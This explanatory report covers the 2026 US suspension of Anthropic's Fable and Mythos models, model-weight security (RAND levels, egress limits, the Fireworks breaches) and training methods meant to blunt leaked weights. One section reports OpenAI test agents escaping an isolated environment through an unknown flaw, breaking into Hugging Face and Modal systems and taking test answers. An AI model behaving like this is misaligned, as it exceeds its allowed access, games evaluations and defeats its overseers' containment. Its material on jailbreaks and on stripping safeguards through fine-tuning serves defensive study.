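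Access returned in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In a 30 June letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable came back worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

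In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI, the body that Kessler named, thought well of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

The withdrawal went about as well as anyone could expect. Anthropic cut off all users' access to the model less than five hours after the letter arrived. The June events also followed the usual cycle of gradual deployment, except that Anthropic did not think the fault justified a pause. Because Anthropic held the only copies, a government with authority over it could also have the model withdrawn.

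OpenAI staged its releases in a similar way. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. It later made GPT-6 Astra widely available but limited access to its strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is roughly the same, except that OpenAI uses one name. Both companies must control the weights to do this, because a stolen copy would come without the filters and identity checks.

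### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

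The letter cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought reports of the models' hacking abilities provided a factual basis for worrying about such users. But the order covered foreigners of every nationality, which the firm called unprecedented.

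The larger difficulty is whether using Fable counts as an "export". US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user never sees the weights or the code. Commerce had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it.

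Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best available reply, that foreigners can use the model's answers to copy its abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with compiled software, from which a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code. The rules still exempt compiled software from the provision on releases inside the country. If such laborious copying does not count as a release for compiled software, it is hard to see why it should for a chatbot.

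In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the statute requires (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler held that "is-informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later.

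The legal argument for the order looks weak, but much less so when a case involves the weights themselves. According to the Harvard essay, access to the weights is probably a release of technology. Export law is therefore better suited to an employee who gives the weights to a foreign company than to a foreigner who chats with Fable.

### The cost of sudden withdrawal

Five senators objected on 3 August to how the administration had acted. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they argued that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will be available tomorrow will plan around that uncertainty. Companies may keep US models out of important work, and allied countries may turn to Chinese systems that are cheap and easy to run. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's own tools might call Fable automatically, so its work could stop even if all its staff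 were American.

The harm to users is easy to believe, but the senators' evidence that people switched to Chinese models is thin. They wrote that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the suspension. That may reflect what investors expected, but it doesn't show that any customer switched. They also cited a company that had to use a Chinese model while investigating a breach in July because American models refused to help. This is a good argument against overcautious filters, but the company's problem wasn't caused by anyone withdrawing a model.

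Their more serious point is that by recalling models carelessly, a government can push users towards models that nobody can recall. A bank that fears another sudden order, for example, may replace a hosted American model with open weights on its own machines.

The senators wanted published standards, notice to the company, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal, but they did not ask the administration to give up the power. Anthropic took much the same view in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statutory process.

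The case for the power is strongest when a developer cannot fix a fault quickly. If someone published a universal jailbreak for Fable, attackers could use it the same day, and retraining a classifier might take weeks. An unnecessary shutdown would disrupt users' work for those weeks, but most could fall back on an older model, as Anthropic's customers could in June. Leaving the model running might let attackers break into hospitals or power companies, and restoring the old classifier settings would not undo that. The power is worth having even if officials sometimes misuse it, though frequent misuse would weaken it for the reason the senators gave.

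To reduce such mistakes, Anthropic is drafting a common score for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, assessors ask how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could learn the jailbreak. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first test if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. With such a score, a developer could respond to a minor finding by adjusting a classifier, and withdraw a model entirely only for the most severe ones.

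### If the weights had leaked in April

Suppose a thief had copied the weights of Mythos Preview on 14 April, a week after the announcement, and everything else had happened as it did.

| Step | What would have failed | What would have held | What Anthropic could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, from April | Defenders' exclusive use of the model | Every repair that people had installed | Warn partners and governments, and give many more defenders access |
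| The uninvited group | Any hope that closing their route would keep outsiders away from the model | Records of what they asked through the hosted service | Close the route and question the supplier |
| Fable 5, from 9 June | The classifiers, against anyone running the copy | The classifiers, against everyone else | Release Fable anyway and watch for jailbreaks that people had practised on the copy |
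| The suspension, 12 to 30 June | The aim of keeping the model from foreign attackers | Anthropic's ability to switch off its own service | Press for an immediate exemption for defenders |
| Later versions | Limits on abilities the April copy already had | Limits on newer abilities | Apply what it had learned from Fable's users, and guard the new weights better |

The greatest loss would have come in the first stage. Defenders actually had nine weeks before Anthropic offered the public a model of this class, and that model came with filters. With the leak, they would have had exclusive use for only one week, plus the several weeks for which many partners had already been using the model. After that, attackers and defenders would have run the same model, often on the same code, since anyone can read the source of Linux, OpenBSD and FFmpeg. They would probably have found many of the same flaws.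 An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw in a target, while a defender has to fix every flaw and then get millions of machines updated.

Defenders would have kept some advantages. Microsoft and Apple have the source code of their own products, which Mythos could examine more easily than the finished programs available to a thief. The partners also had a list of flaws that the model had already found, so they would have known what the thief was likely to find first. If the leak had been known, Anthropic would have had good reason to expand Glasswing at once. It had limited the group to keep the model away from attackers, and restricting the hosted version would no longer have done that.

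A secret leak would have been worse, because Anthropic and its partners would have thought only they had the model and seen no reason to hurry. If the weights had been released in a public torrent, everyone would at least have known about the leak, as they did with LLaMA, and volunteers could have joined the repair work. But more attackers would also have had the model, at least among governments and criminals who could pay for the hardware.

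The leak would have changed the effect of the June order most. Because Anthropic held the only copies, switching the model off denied it to everybody. If a stolen copy had been in use, the order would have taken Mythos 5 away for two weeks from the people repairing critical software, while the thief kept using it. Withdrawal could still have been justified if Fable had a severe jailbreak, because millions of people could use Fable and only a few could run the copy. But officials would have had to weigh that gain against the defenders' loss, which mattered much less while nobody else had the model.

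A later theft would have had similar results, since somebody who stole the weights behind Fable would also have had the core of Mythos.

### Laws that assume recall

The June order relied on an uncertain reading of export law, but the European Union has explicit power to seek a model's recall. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Before the Commission makes a request, the Act's enforcement office can open a structured dialogue in which the provider may offer commitments, and the Commission can make those binding. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process gives a company more chance to respond than Anthropic got on the afternoon of 12 June.

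The EU AI Act takes the idea of recall from product safety law. For AI systems, it defines recall as returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Anthropic could do any of these with a model it hosts, but not with a stolen copy. A company that openly sold access to the stolen model in Europe might count as a provider, so the Commission could perhaps act against it. Article 55 is the more useful part of the Act against a private copy. It requires providers of the most capable models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity.

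California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was more explicit about this limit. Before training the largest models, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. A developer whose weights had leaked could have complied fully with this requirement while the stolen copy kept running. The bill separately required protection against unauthorised access and a report to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours if the weights leaked.

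SB 1047 would also have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. In June 2026, the organisations defending such infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and the first of them regained it two weeks later.

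## How closed weights are guarded, and the breaches of 2026

Anthropic could switch off its Mythos models in June 2026 because it controlled every known copy of their weights. To keep this power, a developer has to protect the weights while using them constantly, since a computer must read them to produce each answer. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND worked out what such protection would take, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies.

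### RAND's 38 attack vectors and five levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are threats to any company, such as outdated software or an employee who gives a password to an impostor. Others include bribery, blackmail, tampering by a supplier and an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 against real targets.

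The experts scored how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. They judged eight vectors feasible for capable states but not for criminals or insiders. Each score covers a single operation, but an attacker can try again. With a 5% chance of success each time, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once.

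RAND then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Standard cloud security, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
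| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight layers |

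SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into an attack. SL4 is meant for operations that the top states can run more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 is meant for the handful they care about most.

The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer independently stopped nine attacks in ten, two layers would let through one attack in 100, and eight would let through one in 100 million. Real layers often depend on the same staff and suppliers, so they would stop fewer attacks than this. An attacker who finds a second, less protected copy of the weights can avoid the layers. RAND therefore warns that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

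RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on LLaMA and on Miqu, which a Mistral customer's employee leaked. There is no sign that anyone broke into Meta or Mistral. Both leaks apparently started with people who had permission to hold the files, so better protection of the developers' own data centres would not have prevented them. SL2 does not cover insiders, so SL3 is the first level relevant to this kind of leak.

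In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It thought off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary technology still had to be developed, probably with help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some believed the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

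### Limits on how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It relies on a model being much larger than its answers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At one megabyte a second, copying it out takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

| Egress limit | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
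| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |

For comparison, Shawn Presser logged a download of all 235 gigabytes of LLaMA that took about 98 minutes, or roughly 40 megabytes a second. Meta could not have made its servers extremely slow, because approved researchers needed to download the weights. A developer that only hosts its model doesn't need to let outside users download them.

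The limit is useful only if the developer notices the transfer before it finishes. At one megabyte a second, the thief has about 17% of the file after two days, which is not a working model, and all of it within two weeks.

Whether a limit on outgoing data interferes with legitimate work depends on what the machines are used for. An English word and the space after it take up about six bytes, so one megabyte a second carries around 170,000 words a second. If the model writes 50 words a second for each user, that is enough for about 3,300 people at once. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 300 megabytes a second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in under an hour. A large developer would therefore have to limit each group of machines that holds a copy of the model, and also monitor the total. Research is harder to limit, since staff may need to move whole models between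 data centres.

This may explain some of the heated debate RAND recorded among its experts. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and would hardly disrupt legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. RAND included them at SL4, where the limit has to be built into hardware because RAND no longer trusts software to enforce anything critical at that level.

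Compressed weights take less time to transfer out, so a developer that limits outgoing data should not base the limit on their uncompressed size. The developer can also make the weights harder to compress, make them harder to find among its other data, or put a forensic watermark in each copy. Watermarking looks especially attractive because it is effective and cheap, but it can't replace a limit that gives the developer time to stop the transfer.

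### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Hackers broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. The company has more than 10,000 customers and runs models for other companies so they don't have to operate their own machines. Inc. Russia describes it as a provider of access to open models, so most of the models it hosts are probably already public. But it also holds private customer data and the changes customers make to models through fine-tuning, which are not public.

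Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Somebody had used the company's internal credentials to read settings where customers' jobs stored secrets such as access keys. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Fireworks said in its bulletin that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or users' queries.

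The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day the intruders used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program there, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Fireworks detected this the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, says the intruders gained access to tens of thousands of files.

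Fireworks updated its bulletin on 9 November, and reports of the update differ on whether the second breach affected model weights. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, says it did, and Inc. Russia lists weights among the compromised data. Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data".

Fireworks initially saw no sign of access to models in the first breach. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later statement in which the company wrote that it had since found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

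According to the quotation, the hackers affected some customers' models, but it is unclear whether they took usable weights. An "incomplete" model could be one that Fireworks had saved partway through fine-tuning, which will often run, or a fragment of a file, which won't. "Impact" could mean that the hackers copied the models or only that they could have. For the second breach, the reports that mention weights are paraphrases. Until Fireworks gives more detail, the theft of usable weights remains possible but unconfirmed.

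The hackers were probably after something else. Fireworks attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group that wanted money and, according to TechRadar, saw it as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models at someone else's expense. According to Infobae, the security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported incidents between October and early November. Wiz did not find a common flaw or enough evidence to blame a single group. In one case Wiz traced, thieves used a company's stolen key to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's Bedrock service in 30 hours before the company fixed the problem. A customer can cancel a leaked key, but there is no equivalent for leaked weights.

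The bulletin is also a reason to be careful with first reports. Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to models, which may have been true at the time, but the investigation later found such evidence. Other companies' early assurances about their weights are also provisional.

### How hosts widen the circle of trust

Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) describes an attack on Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some shared storage, and the key leaked. The attacker copied records of programming sessions from the storage, found credentials in some of them, and used these to get into Cursor's business tools. On 29 October the attacker put a tampered version of a popular extension in Cursor's online marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000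 users.

Cursor depended on Fireworks, and Fireworks depended on the cloud company that hosted its research machines. Each dependency adds people who could leak something carelessly or deliberately. If a developer, its host and the host's cloud supplier each independently have a 1% chance of losing a model in a given year, the chance that at least one loses it is about 3%. If the host's chance is 5% instead, the total rises to about 7%, most of it due to the host. The developer can't reduce this total much by improving its own security.

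Sharing a host with other customers is a further risk. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that Wiz researchers got past the barriers between customers at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core and reached other customers' private models, datasets and code. The three companies fixed the flaws, but a developer that stores a private model with such a host still relies on the host to keep other customers out of its files.

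This complicates the case for hosting a model instead of handing out its weights. If any of the three cloud companies that offered Mythos ran it on its own machines, that company and its suppliers also had to keep the weights safe. Large cloud companies probably guard weights better than a young firm would. RAND's SL3 requires a company's suppliers to match its own security, which would rule out some convenient hosts.

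### What outsiders have taken from the leading developers

There is no publicly known case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model from the developer's own systems. The known cases concern information about models. Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, describes several:

- In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.
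- In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about its AI technology on behalf of China.
- In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used a model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Through them they reached some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository.
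- In late October Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included some business contact information and basic user account records.

On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters. The charge concerns private conversations, but it shows why a developer has to consider the risk from its own staff. As an employee, he may have had legitimate access to much more than the conference room.

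Former employees told Reuters they were not surprised that somebody had planted a recorder. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had been warning leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anybody with access could read about projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size may once have protected it, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Three people also said OpenAI did not regularly review the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments in which it tests new models.

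OpenAI disputes some of this and says it has fixed the rest. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain the weights. If that is right, the Hacktron researchers could not have copied a model from there, though knowing how a company's systems work can help an attacker get further. OpenAI also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint".

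These are real measures, but an outsider cannot tell from them which attackers OpenAI can stop. RAND made a similar criticism in 2024 of the voluntary frameworks published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had promised security in proportion to a model's risk, but had not yet set out concrete plans for providing it.

Other public assessments are brief. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that "We are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). His statement fits RAND's view of SL5, but it is one witness's judgement, and he was not reporting an inspection of any company.

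The same month, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies for better evidence. Their letter, in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), compares taking weights to stealing a finished product, whereas other espionage might yield only a blueprint. The senators asked whether each company could robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, how many people had direct or indirect access to them, and whether the company would tell the government about a theft.

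The number of people with access is worth asking about, because RAND's experts disagreed sharply over it. Some said that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many had access. Those figures are a poor guide to the overall risk from insiders, since the engineer arrested at OpenAI is Saudi and Mistral blamed the Miqu leak on enthusiasm.

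### The agents that left OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the filters it uses in its public products.

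The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The agents could install software only through an intermediary program, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it. From there they moved through OpenAI's research systems to a machine with internet access, then took the test answers from Hugging Face's database. Fortune (2026) confirmed that they had also broken into code that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud platform.

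As of 29 July, OpenAI had not reported that any weights left the company. An agent can act on the internet while its weights stay where they are, because the model produces text on OpenAI's machines and another program turns that text into commands to computers elsewhere. The agents seem to have acted only to score well on the test, which did not require copying a model. OpenAI could also still control the models afterwards, and it deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and closed it to researchers.

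This is good reason to think the weights were not taken, but it isn't proof. The agents used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data, and OpenAI's July updates do not specify what they stored. The company called its findings preliminary.

Even so, the incident is bad news for the protection of weights. OpenAI considered the environment highly isolated, but the isolation depended on software with a flaw that nobody had found. RAND's SL4 is designed to address this problem by putting the critical barriers in hardware. An egress limit would hardly have slowed the agents, because commands and test answers are small, but it could have greatly slowed an attacker using the same route to remove a terabyte of weights.

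### Why no known theft is weak evidence of no theft

Copying weights leaves the original in place and the hosted model working as before, so the theft can go unnoticed. A state that stole a model would also have good reasons to keep quiet, since publicity would warn the developer and give rivals the same model.

RAND reports that most operations by sophisticated, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND cites the 231 cyber operations that US spy agencies carried out in 2011, a figure the public learned from a newspaper two years later. Companies also have commercial reasons to say little about a theft. In their letter, Senators Banks and Grassley asked each company to explain itself if it had no policy of notifying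 the government, so they evidently did not assume that every company had one.

The absence of news about a theft is stronger evidence against one if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that some state has copied a leading closed model. If such a theft had a 30% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of news should lower the estimate to 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%. If the chance were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the 30% case seems much closer to the truth for a secret theft by a state.

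The lack of any sign of a leak or sale is better evidence against a theft by activists or ordinary criminals. They would be more likely to publish the weights or offer them for sale, and people would recognise the model, as they recognised LLaMA within days and Miqu almost as fast. This has not happened to any of the leading closed models.

There is also some indirect evidence against large-scale theft. At the April hearing, the security specialist Dmitri Alperovitch said that leading AI researchers had consistently attributed the rapid progress of Chinese companies to two things, distillation of American models and access to American chips. Stolen weights were not among them. If Chinese companies had the latest American weights, they would have less need to pay to query the hosted models. But this evidence concerns companies that sell AI products, and an intelligence service could use a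 stolen model for its own hacking without giving it to any company.

### Security and research speed

Strong security slows research. RAND expected SL4 to require sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, security would take priority over keeping the service running. If a critical fault appeared on the isolated network, for instance, engineers could not just connect an outside device to diagnose it. The experts disagreed most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and a company's culture.

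Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that in such tight competition AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to keep some of the free discussion found in academic research, because it attracts staff and may lead to breakthroughs. Limiting staff to information about their own project makes theft harder, but it also makes it harder for teams to notice each other's mistakes.

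OpenAI says it does accept slower research when security requires it. After the July incident, it introduced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it repaired the flaws. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". The evidence partly supports her, since OpenAI found the recorder and its security team noticed the agents' activity. But Hugging Face had already stopped the agents on its own systems by the time the two companies were in contact.

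Gradual deployment makes the trade-off harder. To learn from a model before releasing it widely, a developer needs staff to use it, retrain it and examine how it works, so safety research increases the number of people with access. RAND thinks better software can ease the trade-off, because most work does not require anyone to read the full weights. A researcher could submit an experiment and get the results back through a narrow interface, without being able to copy the weights. This would work better for tests of how a model behaves than for open-ended work on its internals.

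A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security loses about five weeks of progress a year. That is a small loss if it prevents the theft of a model that took many months to build. But the company is certain to lose the five weeks and bears that loss itself, whereas the theft may never happen and much of the harm would fall on other people. Competing companies will therefore tend to choose less security than the public would want. A minimum standard for every frontier developer would help, because each could accept the delay without falling behind domestic rivals, though foreign ones might still gain.

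## Training a model so that a leak does less harm

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet protect weights against the most capable states, so a careful developer has to allow for theft. The developer could try to make stolen weights less useful. Researchers have mainly tried to do this by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data or by training a finished model to resist later changes.

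### Which safeguards leak with the weights

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights gets only the safeguards that are part of them.

| Safeguard | Where it is | After a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | The host's customer records | Gone |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate programs on the host's machines | Gone |
| Monitoring and stored logs | The host's machines | Gone |
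| System prompt | Text the host adds to each conversation | Gone; the holder can write another |
| Refusal training | The weights | Present, but easy to remove |
| Training to resist tampering | The weights | Present; removal takes longer |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Nowhere, because the model never learned it | Still missing until someone supplies it |

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that the safeguards companies put on closed models are gone from open-weight ones and "effectively meaningless". This is true of the safeguards in the first four rows, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also explains. Refusal training is only slightly more effective, since fine-tuning can remove it cheaply.

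The *Safety Gap Toolkit* is named for the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards intact and what it can do without them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, and advises developers to estimate it before training. That advice is for companies that publish weights, but a company that only hosts its model could use the same estimate to learn what capabilities a thief would gain.

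### A model that never learned the biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the leading experiment on leaving knowledge out of a model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had commented on the LLaMA leak two years earlier, came up with the idea. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, the team first removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon from the training data.

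The filter had two stages. The team first used a language model to draw up a list of terms that suggest risky biology, taken from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 90% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to separate risky biology from ordinary text. Because most documents passed at the first stage, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

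The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there.

The team compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one and with models protected after training, mainly by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text.

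To measure what the models knew, the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions that cover knowledge close to bioweapons work but are harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a harder test in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. On the multiple-choice version, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering did.

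Filtering did much better when the team trained the models further on the kind of biology it had left out, as someone with the weights could. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were substantially resistant throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much of it as models whose protection was added after training. Circuit breaking soon failed even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia articles, so someone with no bad intentions could remove it by accident. Training on the same articles left the filtered models as ignorant of the biology as before.

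The team found no loss in unrelated abilities when it tested 53 academic subjects outside biology, as well as school and college biology, reading comprehension and common sense. It left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the material it had removed. A filtered model would probably be poor at helping someone develop a vaccine.

### How much work the missing knowledge would cost a thief

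Anyone able to run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands, so O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 is a lot. Each of their own attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. They think finding good training material would be harder than running the steps. The benchmark they used, together with its training documents, cost more than $200,000 to make, and its makers deliberately left out real hazards, so material for an actual weapon would be more difficult to assemble.

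Filtering would stop many people who downloaded a leaked model from a torrent, but a government with its own biologists could gather the missing material. Governments are also among the likeliest thieves of a well-guarded model, and they can afford the hardware to run it. Filtering is weakest, then, against the attackers best placed to steal the weights. A skilled group could also put the knowledge back and share the result, and the original filtering would not protect anyone from that version.

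The protection also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summaries. This is a serious weakness because people now routinely connect models to web search, which can supply the same kind of information.

How serious this problem is depends on how much the model adds to the search. The team argues that the model gives limited extra help when a search tool can find the dangerous facts, because a person could use the tool without the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field. The same may be true of models, in which case a model that lacks knowledge of the field would search badly and miss things. According to the paper,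 there were no known tests of this in large models.

Circuit breaking made models worse at using supplied information, so it complements filtering. But every protected model's safeguards failed when the team both trained it further and gave it the answers. The team also tried teaching models false biology instead of true biology. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

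These results may not carry over to frontier models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size, and the team tested them only with multiple-choice questions. *Open Technical Problems* reports that one attempt at filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It also suggests that larger models may need more filtering if they learn more from each document, and that they may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer might discover that filtering had failed only at the end of a long training run, and have to start again.

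Even so, in 2026 the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* described filtering as one of the most durable defences available and recommended combining it with other measures.

### Tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer that already has a finished model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that seemed able to protect such a model, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

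In TAR, the developer rehearses the attack. It starts with an ordinary safeguard and then repeats a cycle. It simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measures how far the safeguard has weakened, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Written as a formula, the developer looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

a × (average of D(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + b × L(θ)

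Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, D measures how much of the dangerous ability the attack has recovered, and L measures how much ordinary ability the original model has lost. The numbers a and b weight the two terms. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the first term four times the weight of the second.

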